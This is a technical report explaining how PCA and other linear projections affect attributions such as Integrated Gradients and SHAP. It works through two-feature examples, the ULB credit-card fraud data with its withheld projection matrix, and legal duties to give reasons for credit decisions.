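# How PCA and other linear projections separate a model's attributions from its original input features

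## The pipeline: original features, principal components and a classifier

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many measured variables with fewer new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. In machine learning, it is often the first stage of a pipeline. For example, a spectrometer records light intensity at several hundred wavelengths, PCA reduces the readings to perhaps ten numbers, and a classifier (a model trained to assign labels such as "healthy" or "malignant") takes those numbers as input.

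A doctor who receives the label "malignant" may want to know which wavelengths were responsible. Attribution methods give each input of a model a number for its share in one prediction. But this classifier's inputs are ten weighted sums, each combining hundreds of wavelengths, so an attribution method applied to the classifier returns ten numbers, one for each sum. *SHAPCA* (Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues, 2026) studies such a pipeline on medical spectra and describes the result as a loss of the information that links a model's output to the original variables. How far that is true depends on the mathematics of the projection and the classifier.

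### Components from a covariance matrix

Take a table of data with one row per case and one column per original feature, x_1 to x_p, and subtract from each column its mean. The covariance matrix C of this table has p rows and p columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the entry in row i and column j holds the covariance of x_i and x_j, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. A weighted sum of the features, with its weights in a vector a, has variance aᵀCa. The first step of PCA is to find the weights that make this variance as large as possible, with the length of a fixed at 1 (otherwise bigger weights would always win). Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the winning weights must satisfy

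C a = λ a

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C. Multiplying it by C stretches it by a factor λ without turning it. This factor is its eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the weighted sum. So the first component uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second uses the one with the next largest, and so on.

Two features are enough to see this work. Suppose x1 and x2 are standardised, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. Then C has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 in the other two places, and the components are

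z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2

z2 = (x1 − x2)/√2

The variance of z1 is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/2 = 1.6, and that of z2 is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6)/2 = 0.4. These sum to 2, the total variance of the two original features, so the first component holds 80% of the variance and the second 20%.

The eigenvectors form the columns of the projection matrix W, which has one row per original feature and one column per component. The transformation is z = Wᵀ(x − mean). Each entry of W is a loading, the weight of one original feature in one component; in the example every loading is 0.71 or −0.71. Jolliffe and Cadima complain that some authors also use "principal components" to mean the eigenvectors. In this report, a component is always the new variable z_k.

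Loadings are sometimes easy to interpret. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance. All nine of its loadings share a sign, so it amounts to a weighted average that reflects overall tooth size. The second component accounts for 16.7% and contrasts three length measurements with six measurements of height and width, so it describes an aspect of tooth shape. Such interpretations become rare with hundreds of features, because ordinary PCA produces dense loadings, in which nearly every feature has some weight in every component.

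Loadings can differ between analyses because of sign and units. If a is an eigenvector then so is −a, so the sign of a whole component is arbitrary, and two software packages may print the same component with opposite signs. Variance depends on whether a length is in millimetres or metres, so changing the unit of one column changes the components. Analysts usually avoid this by first dividing each column by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix. The components of the standardised data generally differ from those of the raw data by more than a rescaling.

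### Truncation

PCA only rotates the coordinate axes if every component is kept. Reducing the number of dimensions means keeping just the first few components, which give the best least-squares approximation to the data for that number of dimensions. How many to keep is a judgement, and Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the total variance as a common, if subjective, cut-off. The number of samples can also limit the choice. In a genomic dataset they cite, with 59 samples and 21,225 variables, at most 58 components can have nonzero variance.

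When features are strongly correlated, PCA can keep most of the variance in a few components. But PCA doesn't use the labels, so keeping most of the variance doesn't guarantee keeping the information needed to predict them. Parand and Samadpour (2025), in *Assessing the Effect of PCA-Based Dimensionality Reduction on Machine Learning Performance*, reduced 150 spectral bands to two components that kept more than 99% of the variance, and a model built on them predicted soil moisture with an R² of 94.7%. By contrast, in *rCamInspector* (2025), a project on detecting hidden cameras from network traffic, PCA reduced 62 features to 5 components at the 95% variance level and 11 at the 99% level, and accuracy was about 11% lower than without PCA.

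### Perpendicular directions and uncorrelated components

Textbook summaries often conflate two properties of PCA. The directions in W are orthogonal (perpendicular), so aᵀb = 0 for any two different columns a and b. The components are also uncorrelated over the data, so aᵀCb = 0. Zhang and colleagues write that the components are uncorrelated because they are perpendicular, but perpendicularity doesn't imply zero correlation. The axes of x1 and x2 are also perpendicular, yet those two features have a correlation of 0.6.

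Both properties follow from the eigenvector equation. Since Cb = λb, the covariance aᵀCb equals λ times aᵀb, so the covariance is zero when aᵀb is zero, and vice versa. Projections onto perpendicular directions that are not eigenvectors may be correlated. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a common practice of rotating the retained components to make them easier to interpret. A rotation keeps the directions at right angles but generally reintroduces correlation. For example, rotating z1 and z2 by 45 degrees gives back x1 and x2, which are correlated.

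Uncorrelated components also need not be independent. Zero correlation rules out a straight-line relation between two components, but one could still be, for example, a shifted square of the other. If the data have a joint normal distribution, uncorrelated components are independent. In real spectra they may not be, and some Shapley values depend on whether they are.

### Why PCA comes first

PCA is usually applied because the original features are redundant. *ConvVitMamba* (2026) classifies hyperspectral images, which have many narrow colour bands per pixel, and uses PCA to compress the bands because neighbouring ones carry much the same information about the material. Zhang and colleagues explain that spectra are redundant because adjacent wavelengths reflect the same molecular vibration and the peaks are broad and overlap. One of their two datasets has only 484 spectra from 77 patients,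 and each spectrum is a long row of intensities. They add that redundancy also affects explanations, because when many features carry the same signal, importance scores computed on them are spread thinly and change from one training run to the next.

Another reason to use PCA is speed, and sometimes it is the only reason. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trains logistic regressions to tell toxic from non-toxic sentences using the internal activations of small language models. Reducing the activations to five components cut training time by a factor of 57 on one model and 40 on another. The regressions did about as well without PCA, so overfitting was not a concern. The EEG study *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used PCA to save computation and to compare groups of descriptors of different sizes fairly, then repeated the comparison without it. The broad finding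 held, though the figures were not identical.

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, explain the benefit of PCA by its effect on training. With correlated inputs, a model's error surface is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so gradient descent makes slow progress. For a one-layer linear model, they prove that training on components is never worse in this respect than training on the original features. But any gain has to come from dropping or rescaling components, because keeping every component at its original scale leaves the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest unchanged (4 to 1 in the two-feature example).

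Accuracy is not a dependable reason to use PCA either. *Examination of PCA Utilisation for Multilabel Classifier of Multispectral Images* (2025) compared image classifiers with and without a PCA stage. Classifiers built on ResNet50, a convolutional network, did slightly better without PCA. With DINOv2, a transformer, PCA raised accuracy from about 62% to 78% or more when the network's weights were updated during training, but lowered it from 84% to just under 80% when they were frozen.

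### Attributions, baselines and completeness

An attribution for a function F at a point x is a list of numbers A_1, A_2 and so on, one per input, where A_j is the contribution of input j to F(x). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents absence. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline for images is often a black image, and the obvious candidate for standardised tables is the mean, which is a row of zeros.

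An input's attribution depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½. Against (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct, since each compares (1, 1) with a different baseline.

An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the change in the prediction:

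A_1 + A_2 + … = F(x) − F(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. An attribution of 2 then means two points of the model's score, whereas attributions without completeness can at best be used as a ranking.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one input changes and the others stay put:

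A_j = ∂F/∂x_j, at the point x

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate gradient attribution from linear models, where the weight of each pixel measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, with the gradient as its weights. A large gradient value at a pixel means that a small change there would change the score a lot. The method uses no baseline and does not satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from x = 1 onward. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only the input could have raised the score.

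Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from baseline to input:

A_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is taken moves from x′ to x. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method needs a gradient, so it does not apply to random forests and other tree ensembles, which are common in pipelines with PCA.

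### Shapley values and the absent feature

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, brought several attribution methods under this one scheme and named the result SHAP. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are present. Put the d features in some order R, switch them on one at a time, and record how much the prediction changes when feature j joins the set P_R of features already on. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

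A_j = (1/d!) · Σ_R [ v(P_R ∪ {j}) − v(P_R) ]

Two features can be added in two orders. Sarpong and Commey note that exact calculation is generally infeasible with more than about twenty features because it needs v for all 2^d subsets, though there are shortcuts for some models, such as tree ensembles. Within each order, the changes add up to the difference in v between having all features present and having none, so Shapley values are complete. They can still differ from Integrated Gradients. For example, for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients give x1 the full credit of 1, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

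A model cannot run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling the gap. The interventional rule holds the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the data as if nothing were known about the case:

v(S) = E[ F(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional rule, which some authors call observational, draws the absent features from cases that agree with the known ones:

v(S) = E[ F(X) | X_S = x_S ]

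In the two-feature data, suppose x1 = 3 is known and x2 is absent. The substitute values of x2 average 0 under the interventional rule. Under the conditional rule, they average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if the data are jointly normal, because a high x1 makes a high x2 likely. A simpler rule, related to the interventional one, replaces each absent feature with its baseline value, so v(S) = F(x_S, x′_rest).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional rule with a small example. Let F(x1, x2) = x1, where the inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. At (1, 1) the conditional rule gives x2 an attribution of ¼ even though F ignores it, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The interventional rule gives it zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect when they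 fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. The conditional rule gave the other seven non-zero attributions. The objection to the interventional rule is that it creates inputs that could not exist, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 in the first example, and the model's output on such inputs may mean little.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right rule, interventional or conditional, depends on the purpose, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, loan applicants could reset their highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional rankings than with conditional ones. The second simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model on it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes because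 it gave some credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. The loan experiment is the closer parallel to explaining what a particular model did with a particular case.

The two rules agree in general only when the features are independent. Principal components are uncorrelated, and for jointly normal data this makes them independent, so both rules give the same component attributions. The rules still give different attributions for the original features, which are correlated.

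### The composed model

None of these definitions settles what F is. One option is the classifier f, whose inputs are the components. Another is the composed model g, which takes projection and classifier together as one function of the original features:

g(x) = f(Wᵀ(x − mean))

The composed model involves no retraining or approximation. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a neural network whose first layer is fixed to the PCA loadings performs the same as PCA followed by a network. Moving the projection from a preprocessing script into the model doesn't change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two models with equal outputs on all inputs receive equal attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it.

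Now give the two-feature example a classifier. Its score is the product of the components, f(z) = z1·z2, and the case to explain is x = (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The components are z1 = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and z2 = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, and the score is 4. Written in the original features, the same score is

g(x) = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2)/2 = (x1² − x2²)/2

which at (3, 1) is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, as it must be. The baseline scores 0. So does the average case, because the mean of z1·z2 is the covariance of two uncorrelated components. Either way there are 4 points to account for.

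The function is a pure interaction between the components, since neither z1 nor z2 has any effect while the other is zero, but it has no interaction between the original features. There, x1 adds half its square to the score and x2 subtracts half its square. No information about the case is lost, because both components are kept and x1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 recovers x1's value of 3 exactly. The remaining question is what we can conclude from f, W and x about the contributions of x1 and x2 to the score of 4.

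## What an attribution to a component says, and the case where the projection matrix is withheld

An attribution method applied to the classifier f assigns credit to the components. In the running example, where f(z) = z1·z2 and the score is 4, Integrated Gradients gives each component 2. Shapley values with a baseline of zero also give each component 2, because the component added first contributes nothing, the other contributes all 4 points, and the values average over both orders.

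These attributions are complete and correct for f, but they carry very little information about x1 and x2. For x = (2.83, 0), both components equal 2, the score is also 4, and each component again gets 2. But here x2 is at its average and contributes nothing, whereas in the first case it is one unit above average. This classifier's score always splits equally between the two components, so the component attributions add no information beyond the score.

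The 2 refers to a change in which z1 goes to its baseline of zero and z2 stays at 1.41. In the original features, this moves the case from (3, 1) to (1, −1), so both features fall by 2. Setting z2 to zero instead moves the case to (2, 2), which lowers x1 by one and raises x2 by one. An attribution to a component therefore credits a joint movement of the original features, in proportions fixed by the loadings. In a spectrum, setting one component to zero changes the values at hundreds of wavelengths at once, raising some and lowering others.

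### Why components are hard to name

If the joint movement has a good name, the attribution is useful as it stands. "Overall size" was such a name for the fossil teeth, but components with dense loadings seldom have one. In a spectrum of 400 wavelengths, a component could have ten loadings of 0.10 and 390 of about 0.048. The ten largest would stand out in a plot, yet they make up only a tenth of the component's squared length.

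*Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (Salih, 2024) raises two objections to PCA in medical models. The first is that a component has no unit, so a doctor cannot turn its attribution into a statement such as the added risk per kilogram of body weight. The second is that each original feature contributes to several components, which makes its total share hard to state precisely. The first objection holds when the features have different units or the analyst has standardised them. Unstandardised intensities at different wavelengths, however, share a unit, and a weighted sum of them keeps it. A feature's total share is hard to read off a table of loadings, but anyone who has both W and f can compute it from the composed model.

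People often name a component after the features with the largest loadings and ignore the rest. Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe warned against this in *Loadings and correlations in the interpretation of principal components* (1995). Loadings are weights in a sum of correlated features, so their size is a poor guide to which few features could approximate the component. Cadima and Jolliffe recommended using regression to check how well the chosen features reproduce it.

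For example, suppose three standardised features x1, x2 and x3, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a correlation of 0.5 with x3. The loadings of the first component are then 0.62, 0.62 and 0.48, so under the shortcut it would be named after x1 and x2. But a regression on x1 and x3 explains 96.9% of the component's variance, compared with 92.5% for a regression on x1 and x2. This is because x2 nearly repeats x1 and so adds little once x1 is included.

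The sign of a component is arbitrary. A classifier trained on −z1 instead of z1 makes the same predictions, and the component's attribution is still 2, but "high values raise the score" becomes "low values raise the score". Without the loadings, another laboratory can't interpret a finding that low values of a component indicate disease.

Directions can also shift when someone refits the PCA on new data, especially when two eigenvalues are close. Take two standardised features that are uncorrelated in the population. Both eigenvalues are 1, and any pair of perpendicular directions would do equally well. If the sample correlation is +0.02, the first component is (x1 + x2)/√2, and if it is −0.02, the first component is (x1 − x2)/√2. In a sample of 500 cases, chance alone typically moves a zero correlation by about 0.045, so chance decides which component comes first. "Component 1" may be the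 overall level of the two features in one fit and the difference between them in the next. With more features, or with unstandardised ones, the directions themselves can turn by any angle.

The plane that two such components span is usually much more stable than the directions inside it, which partly solves the problem for Integrated Gradients. The sum of the two attributions is the dot product of the displacement from the baseline and the average gradient, both projected onto the plane, so rotating the axes within the plane doesn't change the sum. An analyst can therefore report one combined attribution for the pair, but still has to name the pair.

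### Units and rotations

An attribution always belongs to a particular choice of inputs, but some changes of input should not affect it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* states this as an axiom, affine scale invariance. If we replace one input x_i with c·x_i + d, where c is not zero, convert the baseline in the same way, and adjust the model to undo the conversion, the attributions should stay the same. The paper's example is converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

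Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because rescaling an input changes its distance from the baseline and its gradient by factors that cancel when the two are multiplied. If a score rises by 0.5 points per degree Fahrenheit and a patient is 10 degrees above the baseline, the attribution is 10 × 0.5 = 5. In Celsius, the distance is 5.56 degrees and the slope is 0.9 points per degree, so the attribution is still 5. The plain gradient does not satisfy the axiom, since it changes from 0.5 to 0.9. Shapley values with a fixed baseline do, because they depend only on whether each input is at its actual value or its baseline. Flipping a sign is the special case c = −1, which is why the attribution of 2 stayed the same. The axiom also applies to pipelines that divide each component by its standard deviation.

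The axiom covers only rescaling each input separately, so it doesn't apply to a rotation, which combines the inputs into new ones. In the example, the components get 2 each, while in the original features the same 4 points split into 4.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, which is half of each square with its sign. Both lists are complete, and they don't violate implementation invariance, because that property compares models with the same inputs, and f and g have different ones. We can ask whether a temperature's credit changes when it is converted to Celsius, because it is still the same temperature, but z1 has no counterpart among the original features to compare with.

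The two lists are equally correct, and sometimes the components are the better choice. For the fossil teeth, "this specimen is large for its group" may be a clearer explanation than nine separate measurements. With either list, the reader needs to know what each input stands for.

### Re-encoded features and SHAP

Encoding changes much milder than PCA can also alter SHAP values. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained tree ensembles on US survey data from Virginia to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 and whether each of 25,524 people had public health coverage.

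They first replaced exact ages with age ranges and retrained the model. Age's importance rank among a person's inputs moved by up to 20 places. The ranking is long because categorical features such as race take up several columns. Where age had been the most important input, it often dropped three to five places.

Then they kept the classifier fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. When they grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and used the median age in each, age fell from first to fifth in one person's ranking. They also let an optimiser choose the boundaries to push age down the ranking. The resulting explanations still added up to the model's original decision in at least 88% of cases, so an auditor who checked only for agreement would often notice nothing. Race was just as easy to hide, since merging White and Black people into one category on the health coverage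 task brought its importance close to zero.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to PCA. Replacing an age with an age range discards information, unlike a rotation that keeps every component, and in the retraining experiments the model changed along with the encoding. The experiments still show that a statement such as "age ranks fifth" depends on decisions made before the explainer runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover those decisions too.

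When race is spread over several yes-or-no columns, they add up the SHAP values of those columns to get the total for race, which works because each column encodes only race. A PCA component with dense loadings combines every feature, so no set of components has SHAP values that add up to the total for x1.

### The ULB fraud data

So far, the person explaining the model has had W, but one of the most widely used public datasets in fraud research was released without it. The Machine Learning Group of the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) released 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are frauds. According to *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Popova and Gardi, 2025), European cardholders made these transactions over two days in September 2013, and only the time, amount and fraud label columns are readable. The other 28 columns, V1 to V28, are principal components. To protect confidentiality,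 the publishers withheld the names of the original features and the projection matrix. Researchers still use the data, as in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), which builds on the same 28 columns.

This kind of release has little effect on prediction. Kulatilleke (2022), in *Challenges and Complexities in Machine Learning based Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describes PCA as a common format for releasing confidential data and tests its effect on a second dataset, which has public original features and covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with 23 features each. Of 15 classifiers trained on both the raw and the PCA version, logistic regression and three others had the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed positive cases and false alarms) on both. Most of the others scored modestly higher or lower on the PCA version. When Kulatilleke reduced the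 share of positive cases from 22% to 2%, some classifiers did worse on the components and one did better.

Withholding the projection matrix makes attributions much harder to interpret. *Interpretable Ensemble Learning Models for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) applies SHAP to a random forest and an XGBoost model trained on the ULB data. It also applies LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. V14, V12 and V10 have the largest SHAP values in both models. The paper acknowledges that the undisclosed meanings of these columns limit interpretation, but it concludes that the models rely on "behaviorally meaningful variables" and that the explanations help analysts understand why a transaction looks fraudulent.

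The SHAP results show that two different algorithms relied on the same few directions, which suggests that frauds differ from legitimate transactions along them. A bank could monitor those columns for drift, and a developer could drop columns that neither model uses. But nobody outside ULB and its data provider can tell whether V14 reflects the merchant, the country, the cardholder's habits or a mixture of all three, so the results can't support any conclusion about behaviour.

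The missing meanings also make mistakes hard to catch. In the SHAP analysis of the random forest, low values of V14 push predictions towards fraud. The paper reports that high values do so in XGBoost, and also in its LIME example for the random forest. The arbitrary sign of a principal component can't explain this, because both models used the same column. The models may differ, or someone may have misread a plot. If the column were "distance from the cardholder's home", a reader would easily spot the conflict.

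*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) uses a model that needs no SHAP because it is a sum of curves, one per input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs. V14 again stands out. In one fraud that the model flagged with a probability of 92.7%, V14 had a value of −3.46 and contributed most towards the fraud prediction, followed by columns such as V12 and V4. Fazel and colleagues write that the model can highlight the key factors behind fraud detection and so help card issuers refine their strategies. An issuer that had the projection matrix W could use the model this way, but a reader of the public data gets only a list of column numbers.

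Their results also show that the readable columns, time and amount, explain little of the variance in the components that matter most for detecting fraud. For each column they report a variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that a linear regression on all the other columns explains. For V14 the factor is 1.22, so R² is only 18%, even with the fraud label among the predictors. R² is 13% for V12 and 17% for V10. For the amount the factor is 11.5 and R² is 91%, so the withheld features probably include quantities closely tied to the amount.

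The same kind of analysis can be useful when the features are named. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports mean absolute SHAP values of 0.412 for the transaction amount, 0.287 for the frequency of transactions, 0.198 for a change of location and 0.103 for the hour. Five banking and compliance professionals each reviewed the explanations of 20 flagged transactions and said the explanations gave them the language to justify audit findings. Five people is a small sample, but an attribution to an unnamed component such as V14 probably would not have given them that language.

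*Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods* (Almalki and Masud, 2025) uses a different public dataset, IEEE-CIS, in which columns V1 to V339 are features that the payment company Vesta constructed, such as counts and rankings, rather than principal components. Many of their meanings are also unclear, but a description of a column would be enough to explain its attribution. To explain an attribution in the ULB data, a reader would need the loadings as well as the original feature names.

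An organisation that withholds its projection matrix from the public can still use it internally to explain predictions in terms of the raw features. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) predicts loan risk from data that an encoder has anonymised. Applying SHAP to the encoder and classifier together explains one applicant's elevated risk in terms of the raw features, including heavy use of the credit limit, weak scores from external sources and a pattern of cash withdrawals. This calculation requires the encoder and the applicant's raw data, and the organisation that runs the pipeline has both.

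### Why the components do not identify the original features

The standard software function inverse_transform cannot recover W or the original data from the components alone. It computes Wz + mean, so it needs the fitted PCA model, which contains W and the mean, and ULB published neither. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) criticises an earlier fraud study for claiming that the function can reconstruct the original data from the components.

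The components alone are compatible with infinitely many sets of original features. Pick any square matrix W′ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, pick any mean m′, and invent data by the rule

x′ = W′z + m′

The covariance matrix of the invented data is W′ΛW′ᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the published components' variances. The columns of W′ are eigenvectors of this matrix, so PCA on the invented data returns the published components, apart from signs. Someone who has only z therefore cannot distinguish the true W from the invented one.

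In the two-feature example, z = (2.83, 1.41) came from x = (3, 1). With directions turned 30 degrees from the axes, the same components would come from x = (1.74, 2.64), where x2 is the larger feature. Knowing that both features are standardised would rule out most angles here, but it helps much less in higher dimensions. Even if the ULB data had exactly 28 original features, W would have 378 free angles, and knowing that all 28 features were standardised would remove only 27 of them.

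If the projection matrix is withheld, no attribution method can determine the attributions to the original features, because each candidate matrix W′ gives a different composed model and, in general, different attributions. More computing power or a better classifier would not help.

However, people without W can still work it out if they know the original features of enough published transactions. Each component is a weighted sum of the p original features plus a constant, so it has p + 1 unknowns. Someone who knew the original features of p + 1 transactions could generally solve for these unknowns, so 29 transactions would be enough for 28 features. Withholding W is therefore weaker protection than encryption, because it hides the link between components and features only from people who have neither the matrix nor such a set of transactions.

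### Reasons owed to loan applicants

Lenders can be legally required to name the original features. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons for the rejection. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors that the system actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

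The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons in a scoring system. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In attribution terms, the two averages are different baselines, and using one or the other can lead to different reasons for the same rejection.

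In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it doesn't reflect the real one. Circulars are guidance, which an agency can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

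A notice that read "component 14 was too low" would name something the model scored, but it would very probably fail as a specific reason because the applicant could not recognise the component, check it for errors or act on it. Labelling the component by its largest loadings would bring back the problem that Cadima and Jolliffe described, and the label might leave out a feature that mattered more.

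In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be adequate to explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, also lets consumers request a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment.

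The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision when it rests on certain listed high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring of individuals. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the new date for those on the list is December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," July 2026).

These duties mostly do not apply to fraud detection, the subject of the ULB data. The AI Act excludes it from the high-risk entry for credit scoring, and Regulation B generally does not treat a declined payment at the till as a rejection that requires reasons. The duties matter most for credit scoring. Component attributions are still useful there for internal checks, such as which inputs a model relies on or whether a retrained version behaves like the old one.

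A lender that runs its own PCA has the projection matrix W and can explain a decision in terms of the original features. To test the effect of income, it can change the applicant's income, recompute the components and run the classifier again, which is the kind of comparison the Court of Justice described. A lender that buys only component scores from a data vendor can't do this unless the vendor also supplies the projection matrix, so it would need either that matrix or reasons from the vendor stated in the original features.

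## Gradients and path attributions carried through the projection matrix

If a classifier has a gradient, anyone with the projection matrix W can compute attributions for the original features exactly. For a plain gradient, this takes one matrix multiplication.

### The chain rule

Raising x_j by a small amount moves every component at once, each in proportion to its loading W_jk. Each of those movements changes the classifier's score at the rate ∂f/∂z_k. The total effect is their sum:

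∂g/∂x_j = Σ_k W_jk · ∂f/∂z_k

or, for all the features together,

∇g(x) = W ∇f(z)

In the running example, f(z) = z1·z2, so the gradient of f is (z2, z1). At x = (3, 1), this is (1.41, 2.83). Multiplying by W gives (1.41 + 2.83)/√2 = 3 for x1 and (1.41 − 2.83)/√2 = −1 for x2. Differentiating g(x) = (x1² − x2²)/2 directly gives the same values. The score here increases with both z1 and z2 but decreases as x2 increases, because x2 raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount, and the score is more sensitive to z2.

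Nguyen and colleagues give the same rule for neural networks trained on components. They warn that W may not be invertible, but the chain rule only multiplies by W, so the rule still holds when the analyst has dropped some components. The gradient can then point only in the directions that PCA kept.

Mistakes usually come from forgotten scaling steps. Many pipelines divide each component by its standard deviation before training, so the gradient with respect to a rescaled component must be divided by the same number before it is multiplied by W. In the example, the standard deviations are 1.26 and 0.63, and the gradient with respect to each rescaled component is 1.79. Multiplying these gradients by W without first dividing them by the standard deviations gives 2.53 for x1 and 0 for x2, which wrongly suggests that x2 has no effect.

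The calculation is this simple because the derivative of PCA is the same matrix everywhere. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which arrange data on a two-dimensional map, generally provide no formula for their derivative. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) estimates this derivative around each point by fitting a weighted linear regression, assuming the mapping is locally smooth. The paper uses the estimate to explain a point's position on the map. Carrying a classifier's gradients from map coordinates back to the original features would require the same derivative, so its estimation error would affect the attributions too.

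### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has the form f(z) = b + Σ_k v_k z_k, so its gradient is the list of weights v. The chain rule then gives its weights on the original features:

β = W v

Suppose both components have a weight of 1. Then β = (1.41, 0), so x2 has no effect on the score, even though both components affect it and x2 has a non-zero loading in each. At x = (3, 1), the components contribute 2.83 and 1.41 to the score, while x1 contributes all 4.24. Dense loadings therefore don't imply that every feature matters to the model.

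Statisticians use this conversion in principal component regression, where they fit a regression on the components and then multiply the coefficients by W. If they keep every component and the ordinary least-squares coefficients on the original features are unique, the result equals those coefficients, so PCA changes neither the model nor its explanation.

In logistic regression, β is the gradient of the log-odds. The gradient of the predicted probability p is β multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for all features, so it does not change the relative sizes of their gradients.

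### One table for components and features

Because the projection is linear, the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses in the original features becomes a straight line in the components:

Wᵀ(x′ + α(x − x′) − mean) = z′ + α(z − z′)

At each α, the calculation for g and the calculation for f therefore evaluate the same point of the same model. Let D_k be the average of ∂f/∂z_k along the line. The attribution to component k is (z_k − z′_k)·D_k, and the attribution to feature j is (x_j − x′_j)·Σ_k W_jk D_k. Both are sums of the same terms:

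T_kj = (x_j − x′_j) · W_jk · D_k

T_kj is the contribution of feature j through component k. Summing T_kj over the features j gives component k's attribution, since Σ_j W_jk (x_j − x′_j) = z_k − z′_k, and summing it over the components k gives feature j's attribution.

For the running example with baseline (0, 0), the gradient of f grows steadily from zero to (1.41, 2.83), so its averages are D_1 = 0.71 and D_2 = 1.41. The contribution of x1 through z1 is 3 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 1.5, and the other entries follow in the same way:

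| | x1 | x2 | Component attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| z2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Feature attribution | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

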